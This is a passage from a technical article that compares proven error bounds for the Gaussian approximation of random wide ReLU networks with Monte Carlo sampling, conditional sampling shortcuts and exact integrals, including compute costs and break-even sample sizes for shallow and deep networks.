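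Hickernell and colleagues turn the theorem into a two-stage procedure for a margin chosen in advance. The user must supply a limit on the kurtosis, the average of (Y − μ)⁴ divided by σ⁴. The first stage estimates the variance from an initial sample and inflates it, for example by 21%. The kurtosis limit ensures that the inflated value is very likely to exceed the true variance. The second stage averages fresh samples, using the number required by the Berry-Esseen bound or by Chebyshev's inequality, whichever is smaller.

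They prefer a kurtosis limit to a variance limit partly because rescaling a variable leaves its kurtosis unchanged. Overstating the kurtosis tenfold also often makes little difference to the total number of samples, whereas overstating the variance tenfold multiplies it by ten. For max(F, 0) in a wide ReLU network, the kurtosis is about 5.4, so a limit of 10 is safe. With 21% inflation and 99% confidence, the first stage then takes 59,311 samples. For narrow margins of error, the best settings keep the total somewhat below 1.4 times the sample size that the textbook formula would give if the variance were known. For wide margins the ratio can be much larger, but the total is then small.

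For bounded samples, the Hoeffding and empirical Bernstein margins stay wider than the textbook margin by at least a fixed ratio, however many samples one takes. For the empirical Bernstein formula above, the ratio at the 95% level never falls below about 1.5. In *Efficient Concentration with Gaussian Approximation*, Austern and Mackey (2022) construct intervals that are valid at every N and whose width approaches the textbook width as N grows. They use Stein's method, the technique behind the network theorems, to bound the distance between the sample mean and a Gaussian, with a correction that shrinks quickly in the tails. Because the variance is unknown, they use a small part of the allowed error probability for a confidence interval on the variance, then take the widest margin over that interval. In tests on six benchmark integrals, their intervals were the narrowest at larger sample sizes.

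Voráček and Orabona (2025), in *STaR-Bets*, also approach the best possible width, but they do so with simulated bets. For each candidate mean m, a gambler starts with one unit and bets on whether the next sample will fall above or below m. If m is the true mean, the game is fair, and the gambler's wealth ends at 1/α or more with probability at most α. The interval excludes every m for which the gambler ends with at least 1/α. Earlier methods often fixed the bet sizes in advance, but *STaR-Bets* recalculates each bet from the number of samples left and the factor by which the wealth still has to grow to reach 1/α. Applied to Hoeffding's inequality, this change never widens the interval and sometimes narrows it.

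### The cost of a sample

A hidden layer with n inputs and n neurons computes n weighted sums, each of which takes n multiplications and about n additions. One forward pass therefore takes about 2n² operations per layer, the convention Wu and colleagues use. N samples take N times as many. The activation function and the interval formula add very few operations.

If the example network has 1,024 inputs, a forward pass takes about 2.1 million operations, and 1,000 samples take 2.1 billion. With a width of 16,384 and 16,384 inputs, 1,000 samples take 537 billion. Each sample for a random-weight average also needs a new set of weights. At width 1,024, that means generating about a million Gaussian random numbers, which can take longer than the forward pass. Each sample for a fixed-network average needs only a new input of 1,024 random numbers.

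For a fixed budget of operations, the number of samples falls as 1/n², where n is the network's width, so the sampling margin grows in proportion to n. The proven Gaussian bounds shrink as n grows. If the user has to run the network, as this comparison assumes, very wide networks look like the best case for the theorems.

### Sampling without running the network

In a network with one hidden layer and random weights, the output F is Gaussian with variance A given the hidden layer. F therefore has the same distribution as √A × Z, where Z is a standard Gaussian independent of A, so we can estimate an average over the random weights by drawing A and Z instead of running the network.

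With F in units of its standard deviation, A is 2/n times the sum of max(z, 0)² over n independent standard Gaussians z. Each z is positive with probability ½, so the number of neurons that contribute, K, is Binomial(n, ½). The square of a standard Gaussian has a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom, and this remains true if the Gaussian is known to be positive, because squaring discards the sign. The K contributions are independent, so their sum is chi-squared with K degrees of freedom:

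A = (2/n) χ²_K, with K ~ Binomial(n, ½).

One sample of F now takes three random numbers: a binomial, a chi-squared and a Gaussian. Standard generators produce each in a time that hardly depends on n. If generating all three takes 100 operations, a forward pass takes about 20,000 times as many at width 1,024 and about five million times as many at width 16,384. The shortcut is exact, so every interval above remains valid.

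With other activation functions, A may not have such a convenient distribution, but the shortcut still helps. At a fixed input the hidden neurons receive independent Gaussians, so one can draw those n numbers directly and compute A from them. The computing time is then proportional to n instead of n². Neither version of the shortcut works for a fixed-network average, because the weights that link a random input to the hidden neurons are fixed and can't be redrawn.

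### Averaging probabilities instead of counting outcomes

The final draw of Z is also unnecessary. Once A is known, the probability that the output exceeds t is exactly

p_A = 1 − Φ(t/√A).

One can therefore draw N values of A and average p_A instead of counting exceedances, a method called conditional Monte Carlo. Both estimates have the same expected value, because the average of p_A over A is the overall probability of exceeding t.

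The reduction in variance follows from the law of total variance. A yes-or-no outcome has variance

E[p_A(1 − p_A)] + Var(p_A).

The first term comes from drawing Z, and conditional Monte Carlo removes it. What remains is the variation of p_A with A, which is small because A stays close to 1. The slope of p_A at A = 1 is tφ(t)/2 and the variance of A is 5/n, so to leading order

Var(p_A) ≈ (t²φ(t)²/4) × Var(A) = 5t²φ(t)²/(4n).

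At one standard deviation, the variance of one conditional sample is 0.073/n, compared with 0.133 for one counted outcome, which is about 1.8n times as large. At width 1,024, it therefore takes about 1,900 counted outcomes to match the precision of one conditional sample. The advantage of conditional sampling grows with width because A varies less in wider networks.

This approximation doesn't give a rigorous interval, and Clopper-Pearson can't replace it because it applies only to counts. Hoeffding's interval narrows little because it depends on the range of the values, not their variance. When t is positive, p_A lies between 0 and ½, which only halves the margin. The empirical Bernstein interval is much narrower, though at 1,000 samples its second term dominates.

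An explicit limit on the variance improves the interval further. Over all positive values of A, the slope of p_A is never larger than 0.231/t², so Var(p_A) is at most 0.267/(n t⁴). Bennett's inequality, which Maurer and Pontil state in this form, allows the user to put that limit straight into the margin:

√(2v ln(2/α)/N) + R ln(2/α)/(3N),

where v is the variance limit and R is the range, here ½. For counting, the only variance limit available in advance is ¼. The table compares margins at width 1,024, for the probability of exceeding one standard deviation.

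| Margin from 1,000 samples | Counting outcomes | Averaging p_A |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook normal (not rigorous) | 0.0226 | 0.0005 |
| Clopper-Pearson | 0.0231 | does not apply |
| Hoeffding | 0.0429 | 0.0215 |
| Empirical Bernstein | 0.0444 | 0.0059 |
| Bennett, with a proven variance limit | 0.0442 | 0.0020 |

Counting would need nearly 130,000 samples to reach a margin of 0.0020 with Clopper-Pearson.

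Because A has a mean of exactly 1, a control variate can reduce the variance further without changing the expected value. At one standard deviation, p_A rises with A at a rate of about 0.121, so subtracting 0.121(A − 1) from every sample cancels most of the remaining variation. This lowers the variance to about 0.18/n² and the textbook margin at 1,000 samples to 0.00003. The adjusted values have no fixed range, so a rigorous margin requires a bound on the variance. The second derivative of p_A is at most 1.66 in absolute value, so the variance is at most 0.69 times the average of (A − 1)⁴. Chebyshev's inequality then gives a rigorous margin of 0.0010 from 1,000 draws of A.

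## Comparing the two at equal compute for one hidden layer

Apollonio and colleagues offer their bounds as a way to locate a random network's output without computationally intensive Monte Carlo sampling. The amount of computation sampling requires depends on how many samples it needs to match the bound.

One of their settings is a network with four inputs, all zero, and 1,000 ReLU neurons, with C_b = C_W = 1. Suppose a user wants to know how often the output lands between 0.5 and 1.5. The Gaussian approximation gives 23.1%, and the total variation bound guarantees that the true probability is within 4.7 percentage points of it. A 95% Hoeffding interval is just as narrow after 830 samples. Each sample takes about 10,000 operations and 6,000 random numbers, so a laptop can draw all 830 in well under a second.

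### Break-even sample sizes

The same calculation works for the ReLU network under He initialisation. A 95% Hoeffding interval from N samples has margin √(1.844/N), so it matches a proven bound D at a break-even sample size of N = 1.844/D². The Kolmogorov bound of Apollonio and colleagues is 2.236/√n, so D² = 5/n and the break-even size is only 0.37n. For bounds that shrink as 1/n, the break-even size grows as n².

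| Error to match | Break-even N | n = 256 | n = 1,024 | n = 4,096 | n = 16,384 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollonio and colleagues, 2.236/√n | 0.37n | 95 | 378 | 1,511 | 6,044 |
| From Favaro and colleagues, 20/n | 0.0046n² | 303 | 4,840 | 77,400 | 1.24 million |
| Single-threshold bound, 4.14/n | 0.11n² | 7,050 | 113,000 | 1.8 million | 29 million |
| Taylor bound, about 1.38/n | 0.97n² | 62,000 | 1.0 million | 16 million | 260 million |
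| True error, 0.344/n | 16n² | 1.0 million | 16 million | 261 million | 4.2 billion |

The single-threshold bound applies at one standard deviation, while the other rows hold for every threshold at once. A Hoeffding interval covers only one threshold, but the Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz inequality, with the constant that Pascal Massart proved in 1990, gives exactly the same margin for all thresholds together, so the sample sizes in the table are fair for the uniform bounds too.

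A user who needs only a single threshold can use fewer samples. At one standard deviation, a Clopper-Pearson interval matches the bound of Apollonio and colleagues at width 1,024 after about 120 samples instead of 378, and it matches the Taylor bound after about 282,000 instead of a million. If the chance of a miss must be at most one in a million, the Hoeffding sample sizes grow by a factor of 3.9, so 378 becomes about 1,490.

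The choice of theorem matters far more than these refinements. At width 1,024, the Gaussian formula is as accurate as a Hoeffding interval from 16 million samples, but the 1/√n theorem guarantees only the accuracy of an interval from 378 samples. The proof from Favaro and colleagues raises the equivalent sample count to about 4,800, and the Taylor bound raises it to a million.

The break-even sample size also depends on the weight and bias variances. The bound of Apollonio and colleagues is proportional to ρ, the hidden layer's share of the limiting variance, so the break-even sample size grows as 1/ρ². With C_W = 0.01, C_b = 1 and an input of zeros, almost all of the variance comes from the Gaussian output bias, and ρ is about 0.005. Monte Carlo then takes 3.7 million samples to match the total variation bound at width 1,000.

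Total variation bounds cover every possible event at once, an advantage that Monte Carlo can't match with any finite sample. For any sample, the event "the output equals one of the sampled values" has frequency 1 in the sample but probability practically zero. In practice, though, a user has a finite list of events. For a list of a million, fixed in advance, splitting the 5% chance of a miss equally among them multiplies the Hoeffding sample size by only 4.7.

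### From samples to seconds

If the network has as many inputs as hidden neurons, one run takes about 2n² operations. Monte Carlo then takes about 790 million operations to match the bound of Apollonio and colleagues at width 1,024, and 3.2 trillion at width 16,384.

The next table converts the break-even sizes into approximate times. The times for running the network are based on the assumptions that a data-centre GPU generates 10¹¹ Gaussian numbers a second and that drawing about n² fresh weights for each sample takes most of the time. The shortcut is to draw the conditional variance A and the final Gaussian Z directly, without any weights, and its times are based on a laptop drawing ten million pairs a second. Both speeds are round figures, so the times are accurate only to within a factor of a few.

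| Error to match | n = 1,024, full network on a GPU | n = 1,024, shortcut on a laptop | n = 16,384, full network on a GPU | n = 16,384, shortcut on a laptop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollonio and colleagues | 4 milliseconds | 0.04 milliseconds | 16 seconds | 0.6 milliseconds |
| From Favaro and colleagues | 0.05 seconds | 0.5 milliseconds | 55 minutes | 0.1 seconds |
| Taylor bound | 11 seconds | 0.1 seconds | 8 days | 26 seconds |
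| True error | 3 minutes | 2 seconds | 130 days | 7 minutes |

The published 1/√n bound saves at most about 16 seconds of GPU time at any width up to 16,384. The sharper bounds save much more if the alternative is to run whole networks. That saving grows as n⁴, because the number of samples and the compute per sample both grow as n². At width 16,384, evaluating a sharper bound takes a few arithmetic operations, while the simulation it replaces takes eight days.

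That saving disappears once the user takes the shortcut. The theorem's proof and the shortcut both rely on the output being Gaussian given A, so anyone who knows enough about the network to apply the theorem can also sample its output without running it.

### Two draws are enough

Conditional Monte Carlo narrows the interval further by averaging p_A, the exact probability of exceeding the threshold given A, instead of counting outcomes. At one standard deviation, the slope of p_A as a function of A is never larger than 0.231, so the standard deviation of p_A is at most 0.231 times that of A. The bound of Apollonio and colleagues is exactly the standard deviation of A. Chebyshev's inequality at the 95% level therefore gives

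sampling margin ≤ 0.231 × (their bound) / √(0.05N).

The margin equals the bound at N = 1.07, so two draws of A give a narrower interval than the theorem does. The network's width, activation function, and weight and bias variances all cancel out, so two draws are enough for every network the theorem covers, at any threshold at least one standard deviation from zero. At 0.742 standard deviations, where the Gaussian approximation for the ReLU network is worst, it takes four draws.

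This result holds without the fast generator for A. A user could draw two complete sets of hidden-layer weights, run the input through each, add up the squared activations and average the two resulting probabilities. At width 1,024, the guaranteed margin for this average is 0.051, compared with 0.070 from the theorem. Matching the 20/n bound takes 14 draws at the same width.

Chebyshev's inequality is a poor choice for very high confidence because the number of draws it requires grows in proportion to 1/α, where α is the allowed chance of a miss. Bennett's inequality avoids this growth. When α is one in a million, it needs 43 draws to match the bound of Apollonio and colleagues at width 1,024.

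Adding the control variate reduces the rigorous 95% margin for the ReLU network at one standard deviation to about 32/(n√N). The sharper theorems' bounds have the same 1/n factor, so the number of draws needed to match them no longer depends on width. Matching the 20/n bound takes 3 draws, the single-threshold bound about 60, and the Taylor bound about 540.

Even a proven bound equal to the true error would save very little computing for this network. The Gaussian approximation's true error at one standard deviation is 0.30/n, and a laptop can match that accuracy with about 11,000 Monte Carlo draws, which take about a millisecond.

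### Calculating the distribution exactly

*Exact marginal prior distributions of finite Bayesian neural networks* (Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan, 2021) derives the exact output distribution at a single input for linear and ReLU networks of any width and depth, with Gaussian weights and no biases. Under these conditions, there is no need to approximate or sample that distribution for a network with one hidden layer.

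Their starting point is the characteristic function, which for a symmetric variable F is the average of cos(qF) as a function of q. It determines the whole distribution. With one hidden layer, the output is a sum of n independent contributions, one from each neuron, and the characteristic function of such a sum is the product of the individual ones. Half the time a ReLU neuron is off and contributes zero, so the cosine is 1. Otherwise its contribution is distributed like a product of two independent Gaussians, for which the cosine averages (1 + 2q²/n)^(−1/2) in units where the output has variance 1. The result is

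φ(q) = [½ + ½(1 + 2q²/n)^(−1/2)]ⁿ.

A standard inversion formula turns this into a probability for any nonzero threshold t:

P(F ≤ t) = ½ + (1/π) ∫₀^∞ φ(q) sin(qt)/q dq.

The integrand is smooth and soon becomes negligible, so a simple sum approximates the integral accurately. At width 1,024, one can add the integrand's values at the 18 points q = 0.25, 0.75, 1.25, ..., 8.75 and multiply by the spacing of 0.5. The error from replacing the integral with a sum at this spacing is at most the probability that the output lies more than 11 standard deviations from zero on one side, which is below 10⁻²⁰ by a Chernoff bound. Stopping after 18 terms adds an error below 10⁻¹⁸. Rounding in ordinary computer arithmetic adds more error than either, but the total stays below 10⁻¹².

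The calculated probability of exceeding one standard deviation is 0.15836. The calculation takes roughly 2,000 operations, about a thousandth of the number needed to run the network once. Like a theorem, it has no chance of missing the true value.

The method also works for other networks with one hidden layer. Gaussian output biases multiply the characteristic function by e^(−C_b q²/2). For an activation function other than the ReLU, the factor for one neuron is the average of e^(−C_W q² σ(z)²/(2n)) over a Gaussian z, a one-dimensional integral that a computer can evaluate to high precision. Hidden biases only change the variance of z.

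### Exact formulas for deeper networks

The general result of Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan starts from linear networks, which have no activation function. Their output density is a Meijer G-function, a general function that includes exponentials and Bessel functions as special cases. The output distribution of a ReLU network is a mixture of those of linear networks. A layer of n neurons with k of them on acts like a linear layer of width k, and the probability of k is the binomial coefficient divided by 2ⁿ. There is also a small chance that every neuron in some layer is off, which makes the output exactly zero.

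Noci, Bachmann and colleagues (2021), in *Precise characterization of the prior predictive distribution of deep ReLU networks*, obtained the same mixture in parallel. Their proof adds one layer at a time. Given the previous layer, the next one is Gaussian, and averaging over the previous layer means integrating a Gaussian density times a Meijer G-function. The result is another Meijer G-function, so the argument extends to any depth.

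These formulas are exact, but they can be expensive to evaluate. The mixture has one term for each combination of active-neuron counts, so L hidden layers of width n give n^L terms. In the supplement to their paper, Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan report the computing time for width 100, after dropping terms with negligible weight:

| Hidden layers | Terms kept | Computing time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77 | 24 seconds |
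| 2 | 4,537 | 3.5 hours |
| 3 | 208,243 | 153 hours |

Their formulas agreed with estimates from 10⁸ sampled networks. Evaluating the exact ReLU formula took over 95% of the total computing time, far more than the simulation. They attribute much of that time to the symbolic software they used and expect that a faster routine for the Meijer G-function would reduce it greatly. Even for one hidden layer, their 24 seconds is far longer than the integral above needs for a single probability, but the times aren't directly comparable because they were computing a whole density curve.

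The same paper gives an option that takes less compute, the Gaussian density plus its leading correction in 1/n. For ReLU networks, the printed correction has a factor of 5/4, but the fourth moment in the supplement implies 5/8, which agrees with the direct calculation of the true error. The printed factor doubles the correction, which leaves an error as large as with no correction but with the opposite sign. With the right factor, the error at width 1,024 falls from 0.00034 to about 0.0000003 at the worst threshold, though this is an estimate rather than a guarantee.

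### The comparison at fixed budgets

For the ReLU network of width 1,024, the next table shows each method's guaranteed margin on the probability of exceeding one standard deviation at a given number of operations. The sampling margins are at the 95% level, and the two counting methods use Hoeffding's inequality. A draw of A takes 100 operations. The table leaves out the operations needed to generate weights, and this omission favours running the full network.

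| Method | 2,000 operations | 2.1 million (one run) | 2.1 billion (1,000 runs) | 2.1 trillion (a million runs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollonio and colleagues | 0.070 | 0.070 | 0.070 | 0.070 |
| From Favaro and colleagues | 0.0195 | 0.0195 | 0.0195 | 0.0195 |
| Taylor bound | 0.0013 | 0.0013 | 0.0013 | 0.0013 |
| Run the network and count | no samples | vacuous | 0.043 | 0.0014 |
| Draw A and Z and count | 0.30 | 0.009 | 0.0003 | 0.000009 |
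| Average p_A with a control variate | 0.007 | 0.0002 | 0.000007 | 0.0000002 |
| Exact integral | below 10⁻¹² | below 10⁻¹² | below 10⁻¹² | below 10⁻¹² |

A proven bound can easily beat plain Monte Carlo, which runs the network and counts outcomes. The Taylor bound is narrower until the budget reaches about a million runs, while the bound of Apollonio and colleagues is narrower only up to 378 runs. Sampling can regain the advantage by using the network's structure, but from about 2,000 operations upward the exact integral is better than either the bounds or sampling.

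A proven bound also beats sampling when the user can't accept any chance that the interval misses the true value. For one hidden layer, however, the exact integral gives the same certainty with a far smaller error. The bound is therefore the better choice for certainty only if the exact integral is unavailable or too slow, or if the compute budget is too small even for 18 terms.

The bounds are also more useful than a simulation or an exact integral for covering many widths, because each bound is a formula in n that holds for all widths at once, while the other two methods give an answer for one width at a time. Suppose a designer wants the Gaussian formula to be accurate to within one percentage point at every threshold, for a chosen width and all larger ones. The bound of Apollonio and colleagues guarantees this from width 50,000, the 20/n bound from width 2,000, and the Taylor bound from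 about 170. The leading term of the true error falls below one percentage point at about width 35.

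## What happens to the comparison as layers are added

In a network with several hidden layers, the neurons in each layer after the first share a random variance set by the previous layer. If the first layer's activations are large, the second layer's tend to be large too. A proof for deep networks therefore has to track how a deviation in one layer affects the next.

### How errors pass from layer to layer

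Apollonio and colleagues track Q, the average of the squared activations σ(z)² over the neurons of each hidden layer. Given the earlier layers, the inputs to the next layer are Gaussian with variance C_b + C_W Q, so any error in Q carries over into that variance.

The distance between Q and its infinite-width limit has two sources. The first is new in each layer: an average over n neurons fluctuates by an amount of order 1/√n. The second comes from the layer before, whose own Q was slightly wrong. If each layer multiplies the error it receives by at most m, the multipliers compound, and the root-mean-square error in layer ℓ is at most

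(1/√n) × (c_ℓ + m c_(ℓ−1) + m² c_(ℓ−2) + … + m^(ℓ−1) c₁),

where c_k² is twice the average of σ(z)⁴ under the limiting Gaussian at layer k.

The multiplier depends on how strongly σ(z)² responds to a change in the variance of z. For the ReLU, the theorem gives m = 4√3 C_W, or about 6.9 C_W. For the average, an error in Q actually reaches the next layer multiplied by only C_W/2, because the average of max(z, 0)² is half the variance of z. The theorem's multiplier is therefore almost 14 times too large at every layer. A factor of about 3.5 comes from using a root-mean-square response in the proof instead of the average response. The remaining factor of 4 comes from bounding square roots of sums by sums of square roots, and then enlarging the multiplier to absorb the extra terms.

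### A bound of 88.59 on a probability

Apollonio and colleagues use the convex distance to turn the error in Q into an error in a probability. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same convex set. For a single output, the convex sets are intervals and half-lines, so the convex distance is at least the Kolmogorov distance and at most twice as large.

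The proof uses Stein's method again, but in a form designed for any number of outputs. It first blurs the sharp edge of the convex set with a little Gaussian noise, because the equation for several outputs has no sufficiently smooth solution for a sharp edge. It then adds a term for the effect of the blurring. For a network with one output, the result is

convex distance ≤ C_W × (80/K^1.5 + 48/K + 20√2) × (error bound for Q in the last hidden layer),

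where K is the limiting variance of the output.

Their numerical example has three hidden layers of ReLU neurons, C_b = C_W = 1 and an input of zeros, which gives m = 6.93. The three layers, from first to last, contribute 83.1/√n, 18.0/√n and 3.0/√n to the error bound. Their sum is multiplied by 85.04, so the bound on the convex distance is about 8,859/√n. At width 10,000 the bound is 88.59, which is uninformative because the convex distance can't exceed 1. The bound falls below 1 at a width of about 78 million and is 0.89 at 100 million.

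The first hidden layer supplies 80% of this bound, but later layers halve any deviation it causes, and it accounts for less than 2% of the variance of the output's conditional variance.

The theorem's bound also depends on the units of the output, although the convex distance does not. With an input of zeros, raising C_b from 1 to 10 multiplies every value in the ReLU network by √10. This leaves the distance unchanged, but the bound rises from 88.59 to 331.57 because the term 20√2 has no K in its denominator. A user can rescale the network before applying the theorem, and the best choice makes K about 1.26. This lowers the printed bound from 2,998.50 to about 976 when all four inputs equal 10, but only from 88.59 to 86 when they are all zero.

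In the same table, with C_W = 0.01 and C_b = 1, the bound at width 10,000 is only 0.03 for all four inputs tested. Here m is 0.07, so errors shrink from layer to layer. The input's influence shrinks too, because each hidden layer multiplies the variance that comes from the input by C_W/2 = 0.005. The output's own bias supplies 99.5% of the output variance, as it did with one hidden layer. The bound is small because the network's output barely depends on its input. He initialisation, with C_W = 2, keeps the variance constant across layers so that the input still matters at the output, but it makes m about 13.9.

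The table shows only that the bound is very poor for some settings. Apollonio and colleagues conclude from it that the Gaussian approximation itself is "very poor" in those settings, but the true error for the same networks is small.

### The exact variance of a deep ReLU network

Under He initialisation, the ReLU makes an exact calculation possible. Let V be the variance of the inputs to a hidden layer, given the earlier layers. Each neuron then receives √V × g, where g is a standard Gaussian. Multiplying the input of a ReLU by a positive number multiplies its output by the same number, so the variance passed to the next layer is

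V × B, where B = (2/n) × (the sum of max(g, 0)² over the n neurons).

The factor B does not depend on V. It has the same distribution as A in the network with one hidden layer, with mean 1 and variance 5/n. Repeating the step for L hidden layers, in units where the limiting output variance is 1, gives

A = B₁ × B₂ × … × B_L,

a product of L independent factors. The average of A² is the product of the averages of the squared factors, each equal to 1 + 5/n, and A has mean 1. Therefore

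Var(A) = (1 + 5/n)^L − 1,

which is about 5L/n when the network is much wider than it is deep.

The output is still Gaussian given A, so the one-dimensional bound of Favaro and colleagues applies unchanged, and the Kolmogorov distance is at most 4 Var(A), or about 20L/n. Their theorem for deep networks leaves its constant unspecified. In this example, that constant grows in proportion to L until the depth becomes comparable to the width.

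The Taylor argument for one hidden layer also extends to deeper networks, and gives a bound eight times smaller. For each possible value a of the conditional variance, the probability of falling below the threshold t is Φ(t/√a). Compare this with the straight line that touches it at a = 1. The gap between them is never more than ½(a − 1)², at any threshold:

- When a is at least ½, the earlier limit on the second derivative keeps the gap below 0.28(a − 1)².
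- When a is below ½ and the curve lies above the line, the gap is at most Φ(t/√a) − Φ(t) for positive t. The largest value of this difference over t has a closed form and stays below ½(1 − a)².
- When a is below ½ and the curve lies below the line, the gap is at most 0.121(1 − a), which is smaller than ¼(1 − a)².

Negative thresholds follow by symmetry. Because A has mean 1, the line averages to exactly Φ(t), so

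Kolmogorov distance ≤ ½ Var(A) = ½[(1 + 5/n)^L − 1].

This bound holds at every width and depth and needs no separate estimate for unusually small values of A. For one hidden layer it gives 2.5/n, which is worse than the 1.38/n obtained with such an estimate. The constant ½ is the best possible for a general A with mean 1, because an A that is zero with a tiny probability and otherwise almost constant comes arbitrarily close to it.

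| Hidden layers | Bound | n = 256 | n = 1,024 | n = 4,096 | n = 16,384 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 Var(A) | 0.078 | 0.0195 | 0.0049 | 0.0012 |
| 1 | ½ Var(A) | 0.0098 | 0.0024 | 0.00061 | 0.00015 |
| 3 | 4 Var(A) | 0.24 | 0.059 | 0.015 | 0.0037 |
| 3 | ½ Var(A) | 0.030 | 0.0074 | 0.0018 | 0.00046 |
| 8 | 4 Var(A) | 0.67 | 0.16 | 0.039 | 0.0098 |
| 8 | ½ Var(A) | 0.084 | 0.020 | 0.0049 | 0.0012 |
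| 32 | 4 Var(A) | vacuous | 0.67 | 0.16 | 0.039 |
| 32 | ½ Var(A) | 0.43 | 0.084 | 0.020 | 0.0049 |

To leading order, the true error is 0.069 Var(A), or 0.344L/n, so the sharper bound is about seven times too large. At width 1,024 with 8 hidden layers, the true error is about 0.003. The leading term is no longer accurate for the most extreme network in the table, which has 32 layers of 256 neurons, but treating log A as Gaussian gives a true error of about 0.04.

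### How much the general proof loses

The general theorem can be evaluated for the same networks. The published statement assumes a positive bias variance, but the proof also works for ReLU networks without biases at any nonzero input. With the most favourable choice of units, the bound under He initialisation is

(537/√n) × (1 + 13.9 + 13.9² + … + 13.9^(L−1)).

| Hidden layers | n = 256 | n = 1,024 | n = 4,096 | n = 16,384 |
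|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34 | 17 | 8.4 | 4.2 |
| 3 | 6,900 | 3,500 | 1,700 | 870 |
| 8 | 3.5 billion | 1.8 billion | 890 million | 440 million |
| 32 | 9 × 10³⁶ | 4 × 10³⁶ | 2 × 10³⁶ | 1 × 10³⁶ |

Every entry is vacuous. With three hidden layers, the bound would not fall below 1 until the width reached about 12 billion.

For the network with three hidden layers of 1,024 neurons, the standard deviation of A is 0.121, but the layer-by-layer argument bounds it by 22.4, which is 185 times larger. The final step then multiplies that bound by 155, whereas the one-output version of Stein's method needs only a factor of 2 to cover every event. Together, these two steps make the final bound about 14,000 times larger than it would be with the exact standard deviation and the one-output method. The excess factor from the final step is the same at any depth, but the one from the layer-by-layer argument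 grows almost 14-fold with each added layer.

Apollonio and colleagues also prove a Wasserstein bound for deep networks that avoids the blurring step. For this network the bound is 22.4 times the limiting standard deviation, so the layer-by-layer argument alone is enough to make it useless.

The exact approach also works for the network that gave the figure of 88.59. With biases, the variance passed on is C_b + (C_W/2) × V × B, and its mean still equals the limiting variance. For three hidden layers with C_b = C_W = 1 and an input of zeros, Var(A) ≈ 1.31/n. At width 10,000, the total variation bound of 8 Var(A) is 0.001. This bound applies to every event, including intervals, and is more than 80,000 times smaller than the published 88.59.

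### Depth relative to width

For wide networks, (1 + 5/n)^L is close to e^(5L/n), so the error bound depends almost entirely on L/n. In the table of sharper bounds, 8 layers of 256 neurons and 32 layers of 1,024 neurons both give 0.084. To keep the bound below one percentage point, the width must be roughly 250 times the number of hidden layers, or about 2,000 neurons per layer for 8 layers and 8,000 for 32.

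If depth and width grow together at a fixed ratio, the output never becomes Gaussian. Celli quotes an earlier theorem that gives its limit for ReLU networks. When L/n approaches α, the output, in units of its standard deviation, approaches

Z₁ × exp(−μ + √μ Z₂), with μ = 5α/4,

where Z₁ and Z₂ are independent standard Gaussians. The logarithm of A is a sum of L independent terms, so it becomes Gaussian, and the exponential factor is the limit of √A. Squaring that factor gives a variable with mean 1 and variance e^(5α) − 1, in agreement with the product formula.

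Celli's main results are explicit error bounds for networks with general weights. A corollary shows that when depth and width grow together, the error vanishes if the depth grows no faster than about (½ log₂ n)^(1/3), for weight distributions whose high moments do not grow too quickly. According to Celli, this is the first central limit theorem in that joint limit to cover both non-Gaussian weights and general activation functions of bounded slope.

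The allowed depth grows extremely slowly with width. The expression equals 1.9 at width 16,384 and does not reach 3 until the width is about 2⁵⁴, or 18 quadrillion. Because the result concerns a limit, these figures are not cutoffs for individual networks, but they show how far the condition is from practical architectures.

The explicit bound behind the corollary applies to individual networks, but its constants are already too large to be usable for one hidden layer and grow much larger with depth. For three hidden layers, two of its factors multiply to 6.5 × 10¹⁸, and all the others are greater than 1, so the bound is vacuous at any width below 10³⁸. It also requires the weights to have a finite moment of order 5 × 2^(L+1), which is the 80th moment for three hidden layers.

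Celli obtains much better constants for Gaussian weights and particular activation functions. For ReLU networks under He initialisation, the Kolmogorov bound is of order √(L/n). The paper's introduction gives the order as L/n, but the worked example proves only the square root. The bound depends on the size of the input, although the distance does not, so shrinking the input can bring the constant down to about 60. At width 16,384, the bound is then 0.47 for one hidden layer, 0.82 for three, and vacuous for eight. The sharper bound from the product formula is 0.00046 for three hidden layers.

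Depth doesn't always add error. A step activation, which outputs 1 for positive inputs and 0 for negative ones, discards the size of its input, so a deviation in one layer's variance has no effect on the next. With positive bias variance, each neuron is on with probability exactly ½, independently of the other neurons in its layer, and A depends only on the last hidden layer. Accordingly, the bounds that Apollonio and colleagues and Celli prove for the step function are of order 1/√n at any depth. With C_b = C_W = 1, Celli's Kolmogorov bound is 43/√n, while ½ Var(A) is only 0.056/n.

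### Break-even sample sizes for deep networks

The general theorem for deep networks is vacuous under He initialisation at every width considered here, so it is less informative than an interval from a few samples. The sharper bound ½ Var(A) gives the following break-even sizes against a 95% Hoeffding interval.

| Hidden layers | n = 256 | n = 1,024 | n = 4,096 | n = 16,384 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
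| 1 | 19,300 | 309,000 | 5.0 million | 79 million |
| 3 | 2,070 | 34,000 | 549,000 | 8.8 million |
| 8 | 263 | 4,670 | 76,700 | 1.2 million |
| 32 | 10 | 259 | 4,650 | 76,600 |

The sizes for the weaker bound 4 Var(A) are 64 times smaller, which leaves only 73 samples for 8 layers of 1,024 neurons.

The total computation needed to match the bound by sampling falls as 1/L, where L is the number of layers, because the break-even sample size falls as 1/L² while the computation per sample grows in proportion to L. At width 16,384, a GPU that generates 10¹¹ Gaussian numbers a second would need about 2.5 days of full-network sampling to match the bound for one hidden layer, 7 hours for eight layers and less than 2 hours for 32.

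The sampling shortcut also works at any depth. Each draw of A takes one binomial and one chi-squared random number for each of the L hidden layers, and the computing time hardly depends on width. Averaging the conditional probability of exceeding one standard deviation over the draws gives the estimate, and Chebyshev's inequality gives its margin of error. That margin matches the proven bound of ½ Var(A) after 4.3/Var(A) draws. At width 1,024, this takes about 870 draws for one hidden layer, 290 for three, 107 for eight and 26 for 32. Deeper networks need fewer draws because, for a fixed number of draws, the sampling margin grows as √L while the proven bound grows as L.

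A single draw of A is enough to beat the general theorem of Apollonio and colleagues at this threshold. Chebyshev's inequality gives a margin of about 1.03 times the standard deviation of A, while the theorem's bound is at least 155 times its own upper limit on that standard deviation. The interval from one draw is therefore at least 150 times narrower for any activation function the theorem covers, even if the user has only the theorem's limit on the standard deviation.

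### An exact integral at any depth

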